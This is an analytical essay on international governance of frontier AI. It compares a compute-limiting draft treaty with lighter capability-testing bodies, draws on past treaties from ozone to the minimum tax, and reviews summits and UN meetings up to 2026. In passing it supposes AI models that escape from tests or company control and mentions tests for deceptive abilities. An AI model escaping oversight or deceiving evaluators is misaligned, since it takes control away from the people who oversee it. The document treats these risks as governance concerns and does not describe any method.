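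Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. If other parties suspected a hidden site, the treaty's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors.

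The lighter design follows a proposal from Finland and Norway, which in September asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Their call does not specify the thresholds or create an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out. Other proposals suggest how such an agency might work. Under the Hassabis plan for a standards body, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. An international body could agree on similar tests and convene governments when a model failed one. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* goes further and suggests a political council, a monitoring agency and a mechanism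 to settle disputes.

| | MIRI's draft | A lighter body |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated quantity | Training compute, chips and some research | Tested capability |
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval above 10²² | Not yet defined |
| Declarations | Register of chips, advance notice of training runs | Test results and serious incidents |
| Checks | Chip tracking, resident inspectors, intelligence | Independent evaluators with access to models |
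| Who rules | The United States and China, by consensus | Not yet defined, perhaps the assembled states |
| Penalty | Sanctions, loss of chips, force as a last resort | None stated |

The lighter body would be easier to start, since it needs no inventory of the world's chips, and it would respond to what models can do. But by the time states met, the model would already exist, and somebody could steal it or it could escape. The design also depends on developers bringing their most dangerous models to the evaluators. Models that stay inside the company would have to be tested before internal use.

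States could compromise by agreeing to declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* calls such a bargain between Washington and Beijing weaker than a cap but still useful, because each side would get warning of what the other was building. It would appeal to two governments that both expect a lead to be temporary, but a government that expected a decisive, lasting lead would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

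### What the penalties could achieve

Trade measures can punish either a state or a company. MIRI's draft starts with economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans against states. A lighter agreement could close its members' markets to developers that refuse testing. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to do this even without an agreement. Market exclusion would worry a company that sells abroad if enough large markets joined, but as with the EU's rules, models kept for internal use would largely escape it.

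Denying a country chips affects the forbidden activity more directly. Under MIRI's draft, members may normally buy AI chips from one another, but sellers must presume that sales to non-members are forbidden. This gives almost any country without its own chip industry a strong reason to join. The reason is weaker for China, which already faces American export controls and is building its own supply, and weaker still for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Offering to relax existing controls might achieve more with China than threatening to tighten them. Baker and colleagues suggest that verified limits on how buyers use chips could replace some blanket export bans.

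The other parties can also respond to a breach by withdrawing and resuming their own training. Two host states can always do this without anyone's permission. But if both fear a shared disaster, the penalty endangers the state that imposes it, which makes the threat less believable. Under the lighter design the threat would hardly matter, because leaving would free members from few restrictions.

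To stop violators from simply leaving, MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it withdraws. Scher and colleagues admit this is difficult in practice, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

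A compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach the same capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²², and the ceiling would have to fall by the same factor to keep blocking it. The smallest facility worth monitoring would also shrink. A threshold of 10,000 chips would fall to about 1,100 in two years, and a facility that small is hard to detect by satellite. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, may have reduced the operations needed by as much as about two years of typical progress.

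MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Its technical body could also lower the compute thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which either council member could veto the change. The draft estimates that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that inspectors might interview them and track where they work. But a new approach might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that such small efforts are harder to detect. The ban would restrict many people's work but offer only weak assurance about the projects that could most undermine the treaty.

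The draft mainly controls training and largely postpones the problem of existing models. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can substantially automate AI research, governments must also control how people run trained models. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously have that ability. Fist, Khan and colleagues now find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they are less sure how much it will speed up the field.

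A capability threshold does not erode in the same way, because a dangerous ability is still dangerous when it becomes cheaper to produce. But the threshold becomes harder to enforce as more developers reach it. A compute ceiling could still be worth having for the years before it fails, particularly if governments used that time to improve the other checks.

### What inspectors would learn

Inspections that reassure one state may expose the secrets of another. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would help because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Later that year the two states signed a treaty that didn't cover underground tests. According to War on the Rocks, AI makes this trade-off worse because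 better analysis lets inspectors both detect more violations and infer more secrets from the same data.

Several designs reduce the exposure. The fingerprinting system does not require the inspecting side to keep readable copies of the traffic. MIRI's draft lets inspectors examine training data only under supervision, forbids them to remove any data or storage devices, and allows less physical access to sensitive military sites. The reduced access probably makes the draft easier to sign, but it also weakens checks where a government could most easily run a secret project. No technical method fully removes this conflict, so governments would have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept, as they did in 1963.

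### Great powers and the abuse of enforcement

No international court can force the United States or China to shut down a data centre, and MIRI's draft does not create one. The draft's Executive Council must agree unanimously to order a challenge inspection or act on a breach. Since the council initially has two members, each could block an inspection of its own territory.

Under the draft, neither government has to rely on the council. The technical body must give both governments all its information, and both can use their own intelligence services. An American or Chinese inspector can also refuse approval for any training run above 10²² operations, so each government can veto the other's work. That might be enough to keep an agreement stable while both wanted it, as with some Soviet–American arms treaties.

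If the United States or China cheated openly, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow "Protective Actions", which may include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites, both of which targeted a country without nuclear weapons. The harshest penalties are credible mainly against weaker states, because it is hard to believe that either Washington or Beijing would bomb the other's data centres, or would honour the draft's rule against reprisals if its own were bombed.

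This makes the possible abuse of enforcement more serious. The draft would let governments track researchers, concentrate AI hardware in monitored sites and attack facilities abroad. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon and think its makers might control it. The draft also includes ordinary safeguards, requiring a state that uses force to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and forbidding it to annex territory. But the council reviews such actions, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

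An earlier draft, Article III of *If Anyone Builds It*, gave every member one vote in a conference that would set policy, adopt the budget and elect the council. In the November version, the two council members can amend the treaty alone, and other countries can only make recommendations. The change leaves the countries most exposed to the penalties with no formal way to hold their enforcers to account, though quick decisions may require a small council. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Either design could include both measures, but requiring more parties to approve would slow the response to a real emergency.

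### Missing technology and missing consent

Nobody yet has a reliable way to find small hidden data centres, prove what a chip has computed without trusting its maker, or detect a few people doing forbidden research. An agreement with a very low compute ceiling needs all three capabilities.

Under a more modest agreement, governments could use existing methods to register new chips, admit inspectors to the largest data centres and announce their biggest training runs. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise hold that governments can constrain frontier development in verifiable and auditable ways. But the consent needed for such an agreement is missing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt development, and neither appears on the September list of signatories to the Finnish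 and Norwegian call.

The two kinds of obstacle are related, because governments also decide whether to fund the missing technology, which they can do without committing to a treaty. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but still want the United States to speed up work on verification so that rivals who distrust each other could reach agreements later.

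*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing verification methods through export controls. American officials already have reasons to check where exported chips are and who uses them, and could do so through remote video inspections of data centres and audits of cloud providers. The trial would be politically easier than a treaty, however, because a foreign buyer may accept inspection as a condition of getting the chips, whereas a treaty would require the United States to accept foreign inspection of its own data centres.

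## What state leadership is and whether past treaties needed it

Foreign inspectors can enter data centres in the United States and China only if those countries' governments agree, so someone has to persuade both governments. Supporters of an AI treaty often assume that the two states must lead this effort themselves. Governments have negotiated difficult agreements both with and without the strongest states leading, so the assumption can be checked against past cases.

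### Leading, being ahead and dominating

A country can "lead" in AI just by being ahead of others. Eckersley, in *Rethinking leadership*, calls this front-runnership and separates it from leadership in the fuller sense, which needs followers and a common goal. A front-runner that only wants to win is not leading in this sense, even if its rivals copy everything it does. The United States is ahead in frontier AI, but that alone doesn't bring other governments closer to an agreement.

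Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, distinguishes three kinds of leadership in negotiations over international rules:

- Structural leadership turns a state's power into offers and threats, such as money for countries that join or lost trade for those that refuse.
- Entrepreneurial leadership is brokering, which includes getting a question onto the table and finding terms that all sides can accept.
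- Intellectual leadership supplies the ideas that negotiators use to understand the problem and its possible solutions.

Young also considered charismatic leadership, but saw no evidence that it matters much in bargaining between states. Of the three kinds he identified, only structural leadership needs a powerful state behind it. A diplomat from a less powerful state such as Norway can broker a deal, and a scientist can supply the idea for one.

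But Moravcsik argues in *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* that officials of international organisations have influence as brokers only under narrow conditions. One is that governments would otherwise miss a deal that suits them because they lack information or ideas. A skilled broker can't do much if two governments already understand the available deals and want none of them.

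Eckersley objects that the structural category includes coercion and so does not distinguish leadership from domination. She defines leadership as winning followers' consent or acquiescence for a common purpose, and thinks a state that resorts to coercion has failed to lead. This seems too strict for treaties with penalties, because a threat to cut off trade may push a reluctant government into a treaty from which it gains. A better test is probably whether the weaker state shares the goal and could realistically refuse. American export controls on chips are an exercise of power, because they restrict Chinese developers without seeking China's agreement to anything. An offer to relax those controls in return for limits on both countries' developers would be structural leadership.

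Eckersley cites a survey of negotiators and observers at four climate summits between 2008 and 2011 on what makes them recognise somebody as a leader. A perceived commitment to the common good mattered most. The ability to provide resources and inducements came last among the four types of leadership in the survey. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit how much money influences them, but the result still suggests that a host state risks not being recognised as a leader if it presents its own commercial advantage as everybody's interest.

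### Why a willing president may not be enough

A government that wants to lead also needs support at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for all the agreements that its domestic side would ratify. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

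Suppose a scale measures how strict an AI treaty is, from 0 for no limits to 10 for a complete ban. State A would ratify anything up to 6 and state B anything from 4 upwards, so they can agree on a treaty between 4 and 6. If opponents in A's legislature lower A's maximum to 5, B has to settle for a laxer treaty. A's negotiator gains from being weak at home, because he can truthfully say that his legislature would reject anything stricter. But if A's maximum drops to 3, the two ranges no longer overlap and the states cannot agree on a treaty.

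American negotiators have often used this argument. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The same rule would let 34 senators block an AI treaty even if the president supported it.

Putnam's idea of ratification includes any domestic decision needed to approve or carry out an agreement, not only a vote, so it applies to China too. In 1930, Japan's unelected military had a special say over a naval treaty.

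Domestic politics can also lead a state to break a promise, a possibility missing from the game between two host states. In that game, a state cheats because it gains by cheating. Putnam calls this voluntary defection and contrasts it with involuntary defection, when a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it approved at home. Inspectors and penalties deter voluntary defection but do much less to prevent the involuntary kind, because the government that signed no longer controls the outcome.

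Pressure from abroad can also enlarge a win-set. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy by 1% of national product, Japan to aim for 7% growth, and President Carter to lift controls on American oil prices. Putnam argues that all three governments changed course only because a strong minority inside each already wanted the change for domestic reasons. American negotiators invited foreign colleagues to press them harder on oil imports. Foreign calls for limits on AI might similarly help officials who already favour limits, but would probably achieve little in a government without such officials.

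### The smallest group that gains by itself

Not every agreement needs everyone to join. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) studies situations in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. He defines k as the smallest number of players who would gain by cooperating even if nobody else did.

In a simple example with twenty identical states, each state that restrains itself loses 4 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If m states restrain themselves, each of them gets m − 4, so four states break even and five gain 1 each, which makes k equal to 5. With five members, the other fifteen states get 5 each for doing nothing, which the members will resent. Any member could get 4 by leaving if the rest carried on. But the remaining four would then gain nothing and have no reason to continue, so a group of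 exactly five could hold together if each member expected its exit to end the arrangement.

In the earlier game between two host states, each state got 3 if both held back, 2 if both raced, and 1 if it held back while the other raced. So k is 2, and the states gain from restraint only if both agree to it. In Schelling's whaling example, no group of restrained whalers gains, however large, if enough other ships hunt without limit. The equivalent for AI would be developers in third countries who could catch up while American and Chinese developers waited.

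Schelling assumes that all players are alike, which is far from true of frontier AI. A hundred governments without a frontier developer could all forbid large training runs and change almost nothing. The same governments might be able to make a different rule work, such as testing before sale, if they controlled enough of the market.

Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, model states of different sizes that contribute repeatedly to a shared good. The largest state proposes how much each member must contribute, and the others decide whether to do so. Participation generally rises as the leader's strength declines. A very large leader gathers a narrow coalition that contributes a lot, while a smaller one gathers a broad coalition that contributes little. They describe the older theory, that cooperation needs one dominant state to keep it stable, as "rather thoroughly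 discredited". Their own results also come from a model, but the two coalitions resemble the rival AI designs. MIRI's strict draft starts from a council of two, while the Finnish and Norwegian proposal invites the whole UN to do much less.

### Ozone: American power and a convenient substitute

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase CFCs out, and every UN member state has joined the protocol.

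The United States provided all three kinds of leadership. Its scientists had warned about CFCs in 1974, its diplomats pressed for deep cuts, and members of Congress threatened to restrict imports from countries that did not control the chemicals. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian head of the UN Environment Programme, did much of the brokering. The European Community resisted at first. Young notes that the United States found it easier to succeed once the scientific evidence had changed minds in Germany, which weakened the joint position of Britain, France and Germany.

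DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation for years. In 1986 it accepted the case for international limits, and in 1988 it announced it would stop producing CFCs. It had reason to expect new American rules anyway, and an international agreement would put its European competitors under the same limits. It also hoped to sell substitutes. People still argue about which motive mattered most, but each made a treaty more attractive to DuPont than an American law alone.

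The negotiators wrote trade restrictions into the protocol to enforce it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them, so countries that stayed outside lost more trade as more countries joined. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money to pay for the change. China and India joined after that offer. The protocol could take effect only when at least 11 parties, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, which guaranteed that the first members would form a group big enough to matter.

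American leadership also cost little compared with its benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion, mainly from avoided skin cancer, even if no other country made them. In Schelling's terms, k was 1, so the United States faced no dilemma and could concentrate on bringing in other countries. It's doubtful that either host state thinks it would benefit from limiting frontier training alone.

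### Nuclear weapons: one failure and one unequal bargain

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the mines. Inspectors would look for violations, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

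The affected industry had little independent voice, because the American government owned the plants and private firms ran them under contract. The plan failed even though it had a powerful sponsor, serious ideas and about the strongest enforcement anybody has proposed for controlling a weapon. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed before it accepted controls, and it would not give up its veto. In December 1946 a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

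Under Baruch's offer, the Soviet Union would have had to stop first and trust the United States to disarm later. A better sequence might have helped, but Stalin may have been determined to get the bomb under any terms. The case shows that great power and strong penalties cannot replace a rival's consent. It does not prove that an offer from the leading state is bound to fail, because we can't know whether different terms would have worked.

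The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of the most powerful states. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons, while the other parties promised not to acquire any. Ireland had promoted the idea at the UN for a decade, but the treaty became possible when the United States and the Soviet Union realized they both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb and negotiated a common draft. They could offer civilian nuclear technology, protection for their allies, and a promise to pursue disarmament. They could also threaten to withdraw some of that help.

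Nuclear companies in West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would leak commercial secrets and that American competitors would be exempt. In response, the United States offered to open its own civilian plants to the same inspections. The treaty made the International Atomic Energy Agency responsible for inspections, but punishment depends on the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers have vetoes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons. Far fewer countries have the bomb than many people feared in the 1960s, although alliances and the expense of a weapons programme are also part of the reason.

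Under its terms, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not take effect until the two strongest nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, had ratified it, along with Britain and 40 other states. It did not need every nuclear power at the start, as France and China did not join until 1992.

### Landmines: a treaty without the great powers

Canada, Norway, Austria and a few other governments led the effort to ban anti-personnel mines, with a coalition of campaigning groups. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. His group moved the negotiations out of the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block a decision, and negotiated with governments that were willing to take part. In December 1997, 122 governments signed. The United States, which had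 wanted an exception for Korea, did not sign, and neither did Russia or China.

The leaders could offer little except help with clearing mines and treating victims, and could threaten almost nothing beyond embarrassment. They also faced a weak industry. Mines are cheap and were a small business for most arms companies, and several American component makers had promised to stop supplying parts for them. Resistance came mainly from armies. The treaty requires members to report their stocks and punish violations under their own law, and it allows fact-finding missions, but it has no international penalties.

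Members have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and the trade in them has largely collapsed. The United States followed much of the ban for long periods without joining. This is an achievement for middle powers, but it's weaker evidence that states will restrain themselves when threatened, because many members had no enemy at the border and gave up little.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty, citing the danger from Russia, which had never joined. All five gave notice in 2025 and had left by February 2026. They acted legally, under a clause that requires six months' notice. Finland is now one of the two governments behind the call for common rules on frontier AI. Because it left this treaty over a dangerous neighbour that had not joined, its ministers should understand why a host state would refuse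 rules that do not bind its rival.

### The minimum tax: a leader that left

In October 2021, 136 countries and jurisdictions agreed that large multinational companies should pay a tax rate of at least 15% wherever they operate. The agreement was political and needed national laws to take effect. The Biden administration had revived stalled talks that spring by backing a global minimum. It could offer other countries a share of the taxes on the largest companies, which were mostly American, and it had threatened tariffs on countries that taxed digital firms separately. Some of those digital firms, including Amazon and Facebook, welcomed the outline of the agreement because they preferred one set of rules to many national taxes.

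Under the enforcement rules, if a company's home country taxed its profits too lightly, other countries where it did business could collect the difference. A government that stayed out would therefore lose revenue to those countries without protecting its companies from the tax.

The United States never adopted the rules. The House of Representatives passed a version, but the bill died in the Senate, where it needed every Democratic vote and Joe Manchin opposed it. This was involuntary defection, since the administration wanted to keep its promise. Defection became voluntary in January 2025, when President Trump declared on his first day back in office that the deal had no force in the United States. Congress then considered an extra tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. It dropped the idea after the other G7 governments agreed to an exemption, and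 the wider group of negotiating countries accepted one in January 2026.

The European Union, Britain, Japan and many others have kept the minimum tax, and countries can still apply their own minimum to the local profits of American firms. The claim by a former OECD chief of staff in IPS Journal that the effort "unravelled" when Trump withdrew is therefore a little too strong. But the penalty worked as designed only until it applied to a state strong enough to retaliate, and the exemption then freed companies based in the United States, the most important home country, from the top-up rules.

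### Whether the strongest states have to lead

Leadership by a very powerful state isn't sufficient for a treaty to succeed, since the Baruch Plan had it and failed. It also isn't necessary for every useful treaty, since the landmine ban did without it. Similarly, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has been in force since 1994, although the United States has never ratified it. *Political Leadership and Global Governance* (Morton, 2017) uses that convention and multilateral work on investment rules to argue that states cannot easily use material power to dictate rules.

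However, much depends on what a treaty restricts. In these cases, weaker states never persuaded the states with most of the restricted activity to accept deep limits. The nuclear powers kept their bombs, the largest military powers kept their mines, and the United States obtained an exemption for its companies. One powerful state did accept deep limits, on CFCs, but it had wanted them itself. A limit on frontier training would therefore need both host states to take part, though it is much less clear whether both must also lead. One could make the offer and the other accept it, with a third country supplying the idea or the venue.

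If people call a government a leader only after it succeeds, "leadership helps" is true by definition. One therefore has to identify leadership by what a government did before the outcome was known. By that standard Baruch led, because he made a proposal, offered something for it and tried to win support.

Climate negotiations provide a better test. Parker and Karlsson (2018) used surveys from eight UN climate summits between 2008 and 2015 to find out whether potential followers recognised the United States as a leader. Recognition peaked at Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015. Only Paris produced a treaty, so respondents weren't merely rewarding success. This also suggests that recognised leadership does not guarantee an agreement. Parker and Karlsson still judge American leadership crucial to the adoption of the Paris Agreement, but surveys can't show what would have happened without that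 leadership.

Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, asks why negotiators rejected a system of national pledges and reviews in Copenhagen but accepted much the same deal in Paris six years later. She combines Putnam's two-level game with the theory of the smallest cooperating group, and finds that American domestic politics heavily constrained the terms. So the United States helped to produce the agreement and also helped to limit what was in it. Eckersley studied the last three years of those negotiations and found sustained American leadership, mostly through bargaining. China, despite its stronger climate record, was largely a defensive cooperator until the final year, when it shared some of the leadership with the United States.

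The choice of cases is a harder problem. Montreal and the landmine ban are famous partly because they succeeded, whereas the large review by Hoffman and colleagues found that most kinds of treaty do not consistently achieve their aims. Five or even ten well-known cases can't establish how often leadership works. But one failure is enough to show that power is insufficient, and one success without the great powers is enough to show that their leadership is not always necessary. The claim that great-power leadership usually helps is less secure, because nobody has counted the attempts that ended before anyone noticed them.

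### What carries over to AI

| Case | How AI resembles it | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | A few companies make the product, and access to markets gives governments leverage | No safer substitute does the same job, and restraint alone may not pay |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | One state is ahead, and its rival fears that controls would freeze the lead | Private companies own the technology, and nobody has seen its worst effects |
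| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Two rivals may share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from others | Both would have to restrain themselves, and software is easier to copy than uranium |
| Landmines, 1997 | Middle powers are organising before the host states agree | Host states expect large economic and military gains from AI |
| Minimum tax, 2021 | The affected companies are mostly American, and their home government can retaliate | Other countries can collect a missing tax later, but cannot undo a training run |

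The ozone comparison is the most encouraging one, but probably also the most misleading. DuPont could replace one chemical with another and sell it to the same customers. The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer would be a reliable way to control its agents, which would let it accept strict rules and still sell a capable model. A developer that had such a method might want every competitor held to the same standard.

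Non-proliferation is probably the easiest bargain for the United States and China to reach, because both could agree to keep the most dangerous cyber or biological capabilities away from everyone else while limiting their own developers only a little. That would reduce some risks, but it would do nothing about agents that escape from tests inside American and Chinese companies. States without frontier developers would also recognise the terms from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which non-nuclear states accepted in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The nuclear powers have kept their weapons for more than half a century since then, so states without frontier developers may ask for firmer commitments this time.

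## What national leaders have put on the agenda since 2023

Setting the agenda means getting a question taken up for decision, not deciding it. Since 2023, heads of government have discussed the most capable AI models at a series of summits, at the UN and in Paris. These meetings have drawn a lot of attention to the subject and produced some promises, but no rules that bind developers. States without frontier developers can ask for firmer commitments only if somebody persuades the states that host those developers to discuss such commitments.

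### How a subject reaches leaders

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people in and around the US government in the 1970s to find out why officials took up some subjects and ignored others. In a 1984 book, he argued that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Officials notice problems through statistics or sudden disasters. Specialists refine proposals for years before anyone in power wants them, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. A subject advances when all three come together, usually briefly, and somebody is ready to connect them.

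The autumn of 2026 fits this account well. Leaders already had proposals to consider: the appeal for "red lines" was a year old, and in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), former presidents and prime ministers had joined Nobel laureates in March in warning of a governance crisis. The Hugging Face breach in July then gave leaders a concrete problem. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Two weeks later, leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

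Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI with the arms industry in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was already phoning colleagues abroad about the AI warnings.

Kingdon also distinguished the list of subjects that officials are paying attention to from the much shorter list of those they are about to decide on. AI is clearly on the longer list. His theory is harder to apply to the shorter one because he studied a single government with a legislature that could pass a bill. Leaders can discuss frontier AI at three meetings and have no power to decide at any of them.

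Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that power also works by keeping questions off the agenda. A company or government that can confine discussion to topics it considers safe never has to win a vote on the others. This power is difficult to prove, since a topic may be missing only because nobody wanted to raise it. The best evidence is a proposal that disappeared after somebody made it.

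### Summits and UN meetings, 2023–2026

The signatory counts for Bletchley and Seoul come from *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Paris Summit* (2025), from The Brussels Times, gives the lower figure for Paris.

| Meeting | Convener | Signatories or participants | Notable absentees | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 29, including the United States, China and the EU | Neither host state | Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes |
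| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 11, including the United States and the EU | China | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | 58 countries, or 61 by another count, including China | The United States and Britain | India hosted the next summit |
| G7 at Evian, June 2026 | France | G7 leaders and AI executives | China is not a G7 member | Macron reconvened leaders and executives in November |
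| UN panel and Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | UN General Assembly | 40 experts on the panel, and a forum open to all member states | None by design | A preliminary report, a brief on the Hugging Face breach and a second dialogue planned for May 2027 |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. According to CSIS, Britain thought it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. A tougher text might have gained British support but increased American opposition.

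The subject of the summits had also broadened. Bletchley was a "safety" summit, Paris was an "action" summit, and India called its New Delhi meeting in February 2026 an "impact" summit. The Paris statement (CNW, 2025) commended Bletchley and Seoul for their role in AI safety but only noted the voluntary commitments launched there. This resembles the pattern Bachrach and Baratz described, because a summit's host chooses its theme and can sideline an awkward question without anyone voting against it. But France and India also had a reason to broaden the subject, since most governments have no frontier developer to restrain and care more about access to AI. Many more of these governments signed in Paris than in Seoul.

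The UN's work began with an advisory body that Secretary-General Guterres set up. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, helped to bring about both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had proposed such a panel, so they are not neutral judges of its importance. At the first Dialogue, on 6–7 July, Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI, a network for building countries' expertise and an initiative on environmental transparency. These may help many countries, but none limits what a frontier developer may train.

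### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the Call on 21 September. It contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
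3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The word "mandatory" is odd in a demand addressed to companies, because a company cannot impose a legal duty on itself. That would require a law, which the signatories did not promise to pass. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described them as urging "binding safety measures". This fairly summarises what they want from others, but the Call itself is not binding on anyone.

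News reports gave different numbers of signatories, mainly because they counted different things. The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) gave the number as 20 countries, The Straits Times as 21 countries and organisations, and Hindustan Times as 22 leaders, all of which are correct. IPS Journal later referred to Finland, Norway and "more than 20 other countries", which is more than were on the original list, although the Call remained open to new endorsements.

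The original list of signatories includes Germany, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so the Call is not just a European project. It does not include France, Britain, Japan, India, the United States or China, and no Latin American leader signed. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards need international cooperation, which is the first premise of the argument for a treaty.

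Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews. That comparison goes further than the Call, which asks UN members only to "explore" an institution. A body that convenes states after a model crosses a threshold might resemble an emergency committee more than an inspectorate.

The signatories also did not ask for slower development. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all supported a slower pace a few days earlier, so it is hard to explain the omission by company pressure alone. The leaders may have doubted that the executives meant it, or they may have wanted signatures from governments that hope to catch up with the United States and China and would never sign a call for delay.

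### Executives at the Security Council

On 23 September the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which none of the summits could do. But the United States and China are permanent members, so either can veto a resolution that would restrain its own developers.

*UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises the invited speakers' proposals. Yoshua Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

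Altman said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that people can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard that would apply before release, but its effect depends heavily on who judges the evidence. Altman also asked for common ways to measure capabilities and risks, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities. Xinhua does not report him proposing an authority that could refuse permission.

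Amodei came closer to a plan for negotiations. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and check whether others keep their commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents. The ban would probably be the easiest part to agree on and would add the least, because a treaty has outlawed biological weapons since 1975. Verification would be the main advance, because that treaty has no inspectorate.

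Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, proposed mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He also warned against making decisions out of fear and argued for more open-source AI, which suits his company because it hosts open models. He worried most about a gap between a few powerful companies or countries and everybody else.

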